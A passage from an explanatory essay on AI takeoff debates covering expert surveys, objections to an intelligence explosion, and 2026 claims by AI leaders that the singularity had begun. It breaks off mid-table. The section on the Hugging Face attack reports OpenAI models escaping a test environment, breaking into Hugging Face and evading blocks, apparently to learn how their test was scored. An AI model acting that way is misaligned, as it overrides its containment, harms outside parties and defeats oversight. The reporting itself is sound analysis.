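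More importantly for the takeoff debate, the researcher never becomes more intelligent. Luuk says the simulation captures self-improvement "in miniature", because some discoveries make others possible. But these discoveries only give the researcher more hypotheses to test, without making it better at choosing among them. He replies that even a researcher that chose perfectly would be at most 12 per cent faster than the superintelligent one. That is true in the model, where no researcher can think of a hypothesis that isn't on the list or design an experiment that tests several at once. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that he left this out.

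Goertzel and Loosemore had already given Sandberg this reply. They said that some processes can't go faster, just as nine women can't have a baby in one month, but that an experiment may seem slow only because the experimenter hasn't thought of a quicker one. Instead of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow, an AI might learn the same thing from a series of tiny experiments. They admitted that nobody could know in advance how often this would work.

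AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to both sides. It often predicts in minutes a shape that would take a laboratory months or years to determine. But it learned to do this from well over 100,000 shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. The need for slow experiments is one of the objections that still largely hold despite recent progress, at least for medicine, materials and chip manufacturing.

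### Would the world adopt superhuman AI slowly?

Some delays come from institutions. In another version of the digital scenario, Luuk made ten key steps wait for authorisation, which took twenty times as long as an ordinary test. The superintelligent researcher's advantage fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because it otherwise wasted so little time that the waiting made up most of its total time.

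The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think delays of this kind will determine how AI affects the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. They expect the last step to take decades, as it did with electricity, even if the methods improve quickly.

They especially doubt that adoption will be fast where mistakes are dangerous. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting cases that doctors had already recognised. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hospitals are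 right to adopt such tools slowly when errors like this are hard to find.

They also warn that many people can use AI without using it much. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Test scores can also mislead. A model that passes the bar exam can answer exam questions, but that is a small part of a lawyer's job.

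Most of these arguments concern how the world responds to AI, not how capable AI can become. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before hospitals or law firms change, so an explosion could begin inside the company while the rest of the economy looked much the same. The argument about adoption already allows for better models, so they don't refute it. Max More made a similar point in his 1998 comments on Vinge.

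Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will need real-world experience to master many tasks, and that the need for safety limits how fast it can get that experience. This fits self-driving cars, which companies spent many years testing on the roads of a few cities. It fits programming much less well, because a model can write code, run it and learn from the result entirely on a computer.

Chalmers worries that an AI's abilities might not rise together. It might become far better at programming but only slightly better at diplomacy. He still expects enough abilities to rise together for the explosion to matter, since a superhuman programmer might be able to build another system with the skills it lacks. But if building that system requires years of data from real negotiations, the AI will have to wait for people to hold them.

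### Might people or machines choose not to continue?

Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines wouldn't want one. People might lose interest in building more intelligent machines as an explosion drew closer, or governments might ban them. An AI+ might decide that a more intelligent successor wasn't in its interests, like the machine in Good's science fiction story that feared for its job. This objection is about what people and machines will choose to do, so it doesn't contradict any of the three premises.

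One exception would be enough to restart the process. Chalmers thought an explosion might be inevitable if the first AI+ strongly wanted to create more intelligent successors, but that if an AI+ with that desire came later, the earlier ones might be able to stop it. Competition between countries could also make a ban hard to sustain. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government wouldn't try to prevent AI+, because doing so would make another country more likely to build it first.

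## How far do experts agree when they are surveyed?

Most surveys of AI experts ask when human-level AI will arrive, and only a few ask how quickly AI will go far beyond it. In those few, the median expert gives about a 10 per cent chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow human-level AI within two years, and a 50 to 75 per cent chance within thirty. Individual answers vary widely. Surveys from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because AI has changed so much, but they contain most of the direct questions about takeoff.

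### Early polls and predictions

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) collects several early polls on when machines would match human intelligence. In 1972 the AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when machines would show adult human intelligence. Only 1 per cent chose ten years, and most thought it would take at least fifty, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2006, at a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41 per cent said in more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never.

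Three years later, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got much earlier dates from 21 participants at the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. The participants gave an even chance that a machine would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045. The difference is more likely due to who was surveyed than to progress in AI. People who attend a conference on general AI usually think it is achievable, and little had happened in the field between 2006 and 2009 to explain the earlier dates.

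The fifteen years between the 2009 dates for a child's ability and a Nobel laureate's may not mean that respondents expected a soft takeoff, because the gap between two medians can be very different from the gap a typical person expects. Suppose three people expect a machine to pass the school exam in 2020, 2030 and 2060, and to do Nobel-quality research in 2021, 2045 and 2061. The medians are fifteen years apart, yet two of the three people expect a gap of one year. A survey therefore has to ask about takeoff directly to learn what respondents expect.

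*How We're Predicting AI* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The paper found that experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, and that recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, later found an error in the analysis and reported that the groups looked less alike once she had corrected it. The clustering can still make forecasters appear to agree when they don't, because "in about 25 years" would have meant 1985 to a forecaster in 1960 and 2035 to one in 2010. The study covers only predicted dates, not how fast a takeoff would be.

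### Asking about takeoff directly

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people to fill in an online questionnaire, and 170 did. Müller and Bostrom defined "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median respondent gave it a 50 per cent chance of existing by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

Müller and Bostrom then asked respondents to assume that such AI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely machines were to far outperform every person in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point. The median estimates were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for thirty, but they differed between the four groups.

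| Group | Invited | Answered | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on general AI | 111 | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 5% | 50% |

A median of 10 per cent means that at least half of the experts gave a takeoff within two years a probability of 10 per cent or less, not that a tenth of them expected one. The mean was 19 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. A hard takeoff as LessWrong defines it would take less than two years, so respondents should have thought a takeoff within months even less likely.

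Müller and Bostrom summarised their survey as showing that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. This doesn't describe the most-cited authors surveyed, whose median estimate of the probability that it would arrive within thirty years was exactly 50 per cent.

AI Impacts put similar questions to larger groups of researchers who had published at leading conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists samples of 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of reaching human level. The median chance of this happening within thirty years was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022. Both thirty-year figures are lower than Müller and Bostrom's 75 per cent, but "all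 professions" is a harder test than their "most professions", so we can't tell whether opinion had changed.

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion. In its version, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct:

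| Answer | Probability it stands for | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

If we take the middle of each range, the average probability is about 43 per cent. The same survey found a probability of 10 per cent for vastly superhuman AI within two years. Both figures can hold because the question about the argument allows five years instead of two, and it concerns the pace of technology, which might rise tenfold without any machine being vastly better than people at every profession. A researcher could consistently answer "likely" and still expect a soft takeoff.

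The answers were spread almost evenly across the five options, one of the clearest signs that machine-learning researchers had no shared view. Exactly half of respondents rated the argument "about even" or better in 2016, and more than half did when AI Impacts repeated the question in 2022 and 2023.

### Who chose to answer

The people most interested in general AI were the most likely to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Of those invited from the conferences on general AI, 65 per cent answered, compared with 29 per cent of the most-cited authors and 10 per cent of the Greek association. Toby Walsh (2017) points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 answers came from the conferences and only 29 from the most-cited authors.

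This affected the thirty-year result. The overall median was 75 per cent, although three of the four groups had medians of 60 per cent or less. Weighting each group's median by the number of people invited gives an average of about 62 per cent. This correction is crude, because medians don't combine in this way and the people who didn't answer might have disagreed with those who did. It still suggests that the apparent confidence was partly due to who replied.

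In 2016, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Of the 80 who replied, about two-thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni presented this as evidence against Nick Bostrom's concerns about superintelligence.

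The two surveys' results conflict less than they seem to. In Etzioni's 2016 survey, "more than 25 years" meant any date after 2041, however distant. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey had given human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, so many of them would presumably have chosen that answer too. Etzioni also asked only about dates, so the answers can't show how many fellows expected a sudden takeoff.

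Researchers' views may vary as much by employer as by conference. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading AI companies, conducted in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to develop gradually from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies.

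People inside the companies may know more because they use models the public hasn't seen. But people who expect explosive progress may also be more likely to take jobs there, and staff who own shares have a financial reason to believe in it. Interviews with 25 people can't separate these explanations. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they may have thought it worth worrying about without thinking an explosion likely.

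### How the wording changes the answer

The largest AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast date can depend on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a date of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for every occupation becoming fully automatable. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better should be able to do every job. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about feasibility. Most of the 69-year difference seems to come from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation".

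Sarma and colleagues report that smaller changes in framing can move the date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a researcher can ask for the year by which AI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a given year. Framing doesn't explain why the date for outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, because AI Impacts used the same questions both times. AI Impacts summed up its 2024 survey of 1,580 respondents as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

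#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, now runs the most detailed regular survey. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute questions experts such as computer scientists and economists every month, along with members of the public. The survey began with roughly 340 experts and also includes about 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events in other fields.

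One of the panel's first results shows how easily rewording a forecast can change its meaning. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, wrote on his blog that the average expert saw only a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, as the institute itself had worded it. But the institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most closely matched the "rapid" scenario. A panelist could answer 23 per cent either because they were certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose that scenario or because they saw a 23 per cent chance that everybody would. After a reader pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

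The medians also hide large disagreements within the panel. In one example from Wladawsky-Berger, the most optimistic quarter of experts forecast that drugs discovered by AI would make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter forecast a tenth.

In April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median dates of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives this century. The heads of leading AI companies had predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. Their definitions are usually less demanding, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference of twenty years or more.

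The panel also forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' dates of 2030 and 2050 are for AGI or stages on the way to it. They don't cover how quickly AI would then become superintelligent, so the twenty years between them don't imply a slow takeoff.

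The experts' median forecast for AGI is 24 years away, which fits the pattern Armstrong and Sotala described. The date researchers gave in 2023, 2047, was also 24 years away. But the pattern isn't reliable, since the same question in 2022 had produced a date 38 years away.

### Sorting thinkers into camps

Some writers have compared individual thinkers instead of polling a large group. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* printed Paul Wallich's two-page chart *Who's who in the singularity*. It marked Bostrom in green, the colour for a "true believer" who thought the singularity would happen within thirty years. Bostrom objected that the same chart correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence a less than 50 per cent chance by 2033. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since thirty years from 2008 is 2038. But the label made a cautious estimate look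 like a firm belief, and the colour code didn't show how fast he thought a takeoff would be.

The chart was part of *IEEE Spectrum*'s special report on the singularity, which also printed comments from well-known technologists and scientists. Jeff Hawkins said that a singularity would never happen, although he expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps soon. The engineer Jim Fruchterman found a singularity plausible, but he meant only a major change in the rate of technological progress. A count of yes and no answers would put the two men on opposite sides, though they could be expecting the same future. The magazine later asked another group about human-level AI and published their answers as *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017).

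Answers in people's own words are hard to classify too. For *How Will We Reach the Singularity?*, the market-research company Emerj asked 32 researchers, almost all in AI, to describe the path they expected. It counted eight who expected a gradual change and two who expected an intelligence explosion. Of these ten, only the two who expected an explosion expected the singularity by 2035. But some of Emerj's categories describe speeds and others describe technologies. It put the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy under brain-inspired AI because he expected superintelligence to come from larger neural networks, although he also expects a hard takeoff once AI reaches the human level.

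#### Tomasik's chart

Brian Tomasik, a writer and former Microsoft engineer, made the best-known attempt to explain the two sides. In 2014, on his website Reducing Suffering, he plotted 23 people's views on takeoff against their years of work on commercial software. People with long careers in software mostly expected a soft takeoff. The software engineer Dean Horak had 37 years in the industry and Ramez Naam had 13 at Microsoft, while Bostrom apparently had no commercial experience and Yudkowsky had two or three years.

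Tomasik also described two loose camps. People around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute tended to think a hard takeoff fairly likely and to worry that AGI would harm people. They admired elegant mathematics and were mostly in their twenties and thirties. People in Humanity+ and other transhumanist organisations, which favour using technology to overcome human limits, tended to expect a soft takeoff and less harm. They were more impressed by messy, complex systems, and more of them were in their forties and fifties. Tomasik thought both camps had blind spots and that each often regarded the other as very misguided.

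Tomasik warned that he had mainly chosen people whose views he already knew, so the pattern in the chart may not exist in the wider population. If it does, one possible explanation is that building real software teaches people how slowly complicated systems improve, but the chart can't establish this.

Suppose there are 400 thinkers, of whom 200 have long software careers, and exactly half of each group expect a hard takeoff. Experience therefore makes no difference. Now suppose that a list-maker has a 10 per cent chance of hearing about someone because they argue for a hard takeoff, and a separate 10 per cent chance of hearing about someone because of their software career. Nobody with neither of these makes the list. The people on the list would be:

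| | Expect a hard takeoff | Expect a soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Long software career | 19 | 10 |
| No software career | 10 | 0 |

On this list, everyone without software experience expects a hard takeoff, but only about two-thirds of the experienced people do. This difference comes entirely from how the list-maker heard of the people on it.

Even a random sample wouldn't show whether experience changes what people believe. Someone who at 22 expects an intelligence explosion may join a research institute instead of spending thirty years at a software company, so the belief would cause the lack of experience. Age could also explain the difference, since nobody in their twenties has worked for thirty years. Even if experience did change people's beliefs, that wouldn't show that the experienced people were right. Yampolskiy suggested to Tomasik that being too close to something can stop people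 from seeing the big picture.

Some of the data points are also guesses. Tomasik assumed that Elon Musk expected a hard takeoff because Musk predicted human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about it, which is mostly evidence about when such AI will arrive. He counted Bill Gates's 33 years at Microsoft as about 20 because Gates spent much of that time on business. In 2019 Richard Loosemore asked Tomasik to move him on the chart. Some people also don't fit the pattern. Christiano was still a graduate student and thought a sudden leap very unlikely, while Gates had decades of experience and expected AI to become extremely powerful soon after people worked out how to build it.

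Tomasik compared his chart with Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which respondents gave a takeoff within two years a mean probability of 19 per cent, with a standard deviation of 24. He calculated that if the answers followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of respondents would have given a probability above 43 per cent. He doubted that the answers followed a bell curve, and they can't have, because more than a fifth of respondents would then have given a probability below zero.

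### Why do people with the same evidence disagree?

Shared institutions can make agreement look stronger than it is. People who attend the same conferences and read the same books tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them adds less information than asking the same number of strangers. If the errors of any two people in a group of n have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

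n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 among the judgements of the 72 respondents from the conferences on general AI would make them equivalent to only about nine independent judgements. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but that possibility is a good reason not to count a camp's shared opinion as dozens of separate judgements.

Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Different definitions explain only some of the disagreement.

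In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the causes of disagreement in interviews recorded between 2018 and 2026 for the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an American show with many guests from AI. Two language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and a third combined the results. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which don't depend on any other disagreement.

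The researchers compared 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about whether AI threatens human survival. Claims about present facts made up about 39 per cent of the premises but only 19 per cent of the root disagreements. Causal claims made up 29 per cent of the premises and 40 per cent of the root disagreements, while forecasts made up 11 and 26 per cent. Values accounted for only 11 per cent of the root disagreements. Optimists and pessimists therefore mostly agreed about what AI could do and what outcomes would be bad, but disagreed about how AI would develop and what would follow.

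The podcast's host chose the guests, so the percentages may not hold for experts in general. Some comparisons match a statement from 2018 with one from 2026, and the speakers might have agreed if they had spoken in the same year. For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to infer some premises that the speaker never stated. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but they did not check how the models had compared the arguments.

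Takeoff was central to the study's main example, a comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy, although the study didn't set out to examine it. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. Koçak and colleagues traced most of the men's dispute to whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the men's other disagreements followed from that one. The two also disagreed about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure. Talking for longer might not have led them to agree. In an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues cite, experts with opposing views on AI risk spent months discussing their differences and hardly changed their minds.

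## Had a takeoff begun by 2026, as some AI leaders said?

Between June 2025 and October 2026, several leaders of AI companies said that a takeoff or the singularity had begun. Their statements combine three claims that need different evidence. The first, that AI is improving quickly, has strong support. The second, that AI is speeding up research on AI, is very probably true, though Anthropic, which has published a good deal about its own case, has found no sustained doubling of its pace. Nobody has shown the third, that this speed-up now compounds without human help, as it would in Good's intelligence explosion.

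### The declarations

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, first declared that "the takeoff has started" in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, but he described a very soft one. He expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and the change to feel "impressive but manageable" to those living through it. Progress would follow one smooth curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is close to Kurzweil's view. He also wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". That phrase suggests Vinge's school, which holds that nobody can see beyond that point, but Altman made predictions about what lay beyond it.

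Altman's claim about self-improvement was modest. Researchers were using AI to do AI research faster, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that it wasn't the same as an AI updating its own code with no human involved. Kahn (2025) made a bolder claim in *Past the event horizon?*, describing the event horizon to *Fortune* readers as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

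Altman also mentioned two slower feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day build more robots and chip factories. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could have novel insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The forecast for 2026 has held up well. Shivam reports in *AI singularity explained* that in July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to settle for decades.

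On 19 May 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed the main presentation at Google's developer conference by saying that we were at "the foothills of the singularity". He also said that AGI was on the horizon (NDTV, *Google's AI Boss Hints Bots May Surpass Human Intelligence Soon*). When a reporter asked him about the word "singularity" a few hours later, he said that he and his colleagues had debated whether to use it, and that to him it means "the era that we're in" (Semafor, *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*).

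That explanation doesn't quite fit the metaphor, because foothills come before the mountain. But Hassabis plainly didn't mean that an explosion was under way. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* reports that he expects very fast but incremental improvement, and doesn't expect superintelligence to arrive suddenly on a particular day.

Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July 2026. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances in AI. That post included an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Three days later, the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Musk's post came first, although some news reports describe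 him as agreeing with Altman.

Neither man explained the term. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took Altman to mean that the technology could now improve itself, but none of the remarks it quotes contain that claim. Altman said he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch without being serious, and that he expected it to be "hugely positive".

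#### Clark's lecture

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most detailed case in a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a time when AI makes science and technology advance so quickly that people struggle to keep up. Clark said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it had started, and quoted Vinge's 1993 prediction in support.

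Clark's evidence came mostly from science. AI systems had proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment. He stressed that in most of these cases the same general model did the work. He also argued that discovery requires creativity, so an AI that can make discoveries should be able to do AI research too.

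Clark's own definition, though, requires the whole of science to be speeding up. He gave examples of discoveries and test results, but no measurement of how fast science as a whole is moving. He also pointed out that a shortage of laboratories and clinical trials might hold science back. If each of the world's roughly ten million scientists directed a hundred AI researchers, there would be a billion more researchers, but not nearly enough places to test their ideas. This is the objection about slow experiments, which Clark treats as a reason to build more laboratories.

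His economic forecast is surprisingly mild for a singularity. In Anthropic's modelling, American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI could do a broad range of tasks by itself and businesses adopted it quickly. American output in 2026 is about $32 trillion, so reaching that would take growth of a little over 8 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary for a rich country, but it is slower than Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years by growing about 19 per cent a year.

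All four men run or helped found companies that develop AI and raise money from investors who expect the technology to become enormously powerful. Clark acknowledged this conflict of interest more openly than the others, calling himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. He used the lecture to ask for rules and restraint as well as investment. The men's position gives them knowledge that outsiders lack, since they see new models months before the public does, but it is also a good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on their word.

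### What would count as a singularity?

Most of the researchers whom reporters asked about Altman's remark disagreed with him, and each had a different test in mind.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used Altman's own forecasts to argue that a takeoff had not begun. In TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026), he answered, "No, and nor does Altman". A month earlier, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, so by his own account the AI that would drive a takeoff was more than a year and a half away. Even Yampolskiy, who expects a hard takeoff, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity".

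Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. In his view, today's systems still lack continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) makes the same objection. Developers train a model, fix its internal numbers and release it, so it doesn't learn from its work as an employee does. Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, two Stanford professors, have raised $110 million for Noeri, a company that plans to build models that keep learning in use.

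A takeoff may not need continual learning. A model that never changed could still design and train a better successor, which could do the same. Good's argument was about machines that design other machines, so a series of fixed models would fit it. Continual learning would matter more for speed, because a model could improve while working rather than only through a long training run.

Bostrom also doubted that anyone would notice the moment of crossing. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to falling into a black hole, where everything still seems normal to the person who has just passed the point of no return. The feedback models offer some mathematical support for this, since their explosive and steady paths look almost the same for the first year or so. If he is right, confidently denying that a takeoff has begun is as hard to justify as confidently declaring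 that it has.

Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology investor, told TechCentral that the singularity begins when Claude designs and writes the next version of Claude with only marginal human oversight, and he thought that this had started. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand whom TechCentral also interviewed, accepted that test but thought that AI hadn't yet met it. Hassabis has proposed a test for AGI, which would ordinarily come before the singularity. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1901 and see whether it could make the discoveries that Einstein published in 1905. A model could pass that test and still be bad at building AI.

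#### The attack on Hugging Face

James Barrat, who has written for years about the dangers of advanced AI, was the only person in Shivam's account who agreed with Altman. He cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control".

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models found an unknown flaw, escaped from the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions over several days and found that the attackers changed tactics whenever it blocked a route. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI took several more days to discover that its own agents were responsible.

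Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that losing control of an AI was only part of what he would expect from a singularity. He said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later investigated and found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, which supports his point that the models were pursuing an assigned task.

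Barrat is more convincing about control, since nobody stopped the attack while it was happening. But the models were no more capable afterward. The incident shows that AI can be dangerous before a takeoff, and it provides very little evidence about whether one has begun.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR also publishes the best-known measurement of AI progress. It gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a human expert. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes about half the time. According to Shivam, this rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to about twelve hours in early 2026. That 180-fold increase means the horizon doubled roughly every three months. In January 2026, METR itself estimated the doubling time at 89 days. Over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, it was about seven months.

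An AI with a twelve-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks, so a twelve-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can replace an employee for a day and a half.

In the spring of 2026, METR also estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said it couldn't reliably measure anything longer with its existing tasks. If progress had sped up sharply that summer, METR's chart might not have shown it. So when Musk and Altman said the singularity had arrived, nobody could use the most quoted measure of AI progress to confirm or refute the claim.

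Other tests also show rapid improvement. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, was 8 per cent when it came out in January 2025, and Clark reported 67.7 per cent in October 2026. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems, rose from 2 to 94 per cent in just under two years. For TheoPhysEval, physicists wrote 50 theoretical physics problems and kept them unpublished so that no AI could have learned the answers. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, at first scored in the high eighties, but when the physicists checked its apparent mistakes, they found that several of their own answers were wrong, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

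ProgramBench shows how much an impression of suddenness can depend on the scoring. A model receives a finished program and its manual, but not the source code, and has to rebuild the program. When the test appeared in May 2026, no model rebuilt any of the 200 programs perfectly. Later that year, Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt 18.5 per cent of them perfectly. If we also count programs that pass more than 95 per cent of the checks, the best score rose from 3 to 70.5 per cent. The strict score stayed at zero while models were getting closer to success, so it made progress look more sudden than it was.

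Progress is also uneven. Humanity's Sixth Sense contains questions about pictures and short videos that most people find easy, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People score about 93 per cent and GPT-6 Astra about 54. Clark finds the model's score impressive for a system not designed specifically for visual reasoning. The score also means that a system can beat most physicists at physics and still fall well short of human-level AI under any definition that includes everyday understanding of the physical world.

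Release dates are weaker evidence. Shivam cites a Forbes count in which Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's next leading model came out 186 days later, and the one after that took 73 days. But a company can release models more often by making each improvement smaller, and it chooses version numbers partly for marketing.

#### Is the pace itself increasing?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it can still measure progress after models reach the top score on one of them. The best score was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's average of 14 since September 2024. The difference is small enough that the choice of models and dates could explain it.

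Epoch found that the best score on this index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Progress then stayed at roughly that new rate through the period in which AI leaders said the takeoff had begun.

The index alone can't settle the question. A point doesn't necessarily represent a fixed amount of ability, so one could argue that each additional point near the top represents a larger gain. But people who say that AI progress sped up dramatically in 2026 need other evidence.

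### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and later posts give some of the most detailed published figures on how AI contributes to its own development. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, up from the low single digits in February 2025. Clark said in his lecture that the company's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did during its first four years.

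Producing ten times as much code doesn't mean that research moves ten times faster. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers who can produce code quickly will write some they would otherwise have skipped.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so an independent check would be valuable. Even if the figure is accurate, it implies a limited speed-up. If Claude does 26 per cent of the work by itself and the human researchers spend all their time on the other 74 per cent, they finish about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

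These estimates fit another result from Anthropic, which looked for a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress due to AI and didn't find one. This result is more persuasive than the company's other figures, because an AI company has more to gain from reporting that its product has transformed research. The effect could still be large, since making progress 50 per cent faster would give three years' worth of advances in two years.

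#### AI against human researchers

Several tests compare AI with people on parts of AI research. Shivam reports the first two in this table, which are Anthropic's own, and Clark described the others in his newsletter.

| Task | AI | People |
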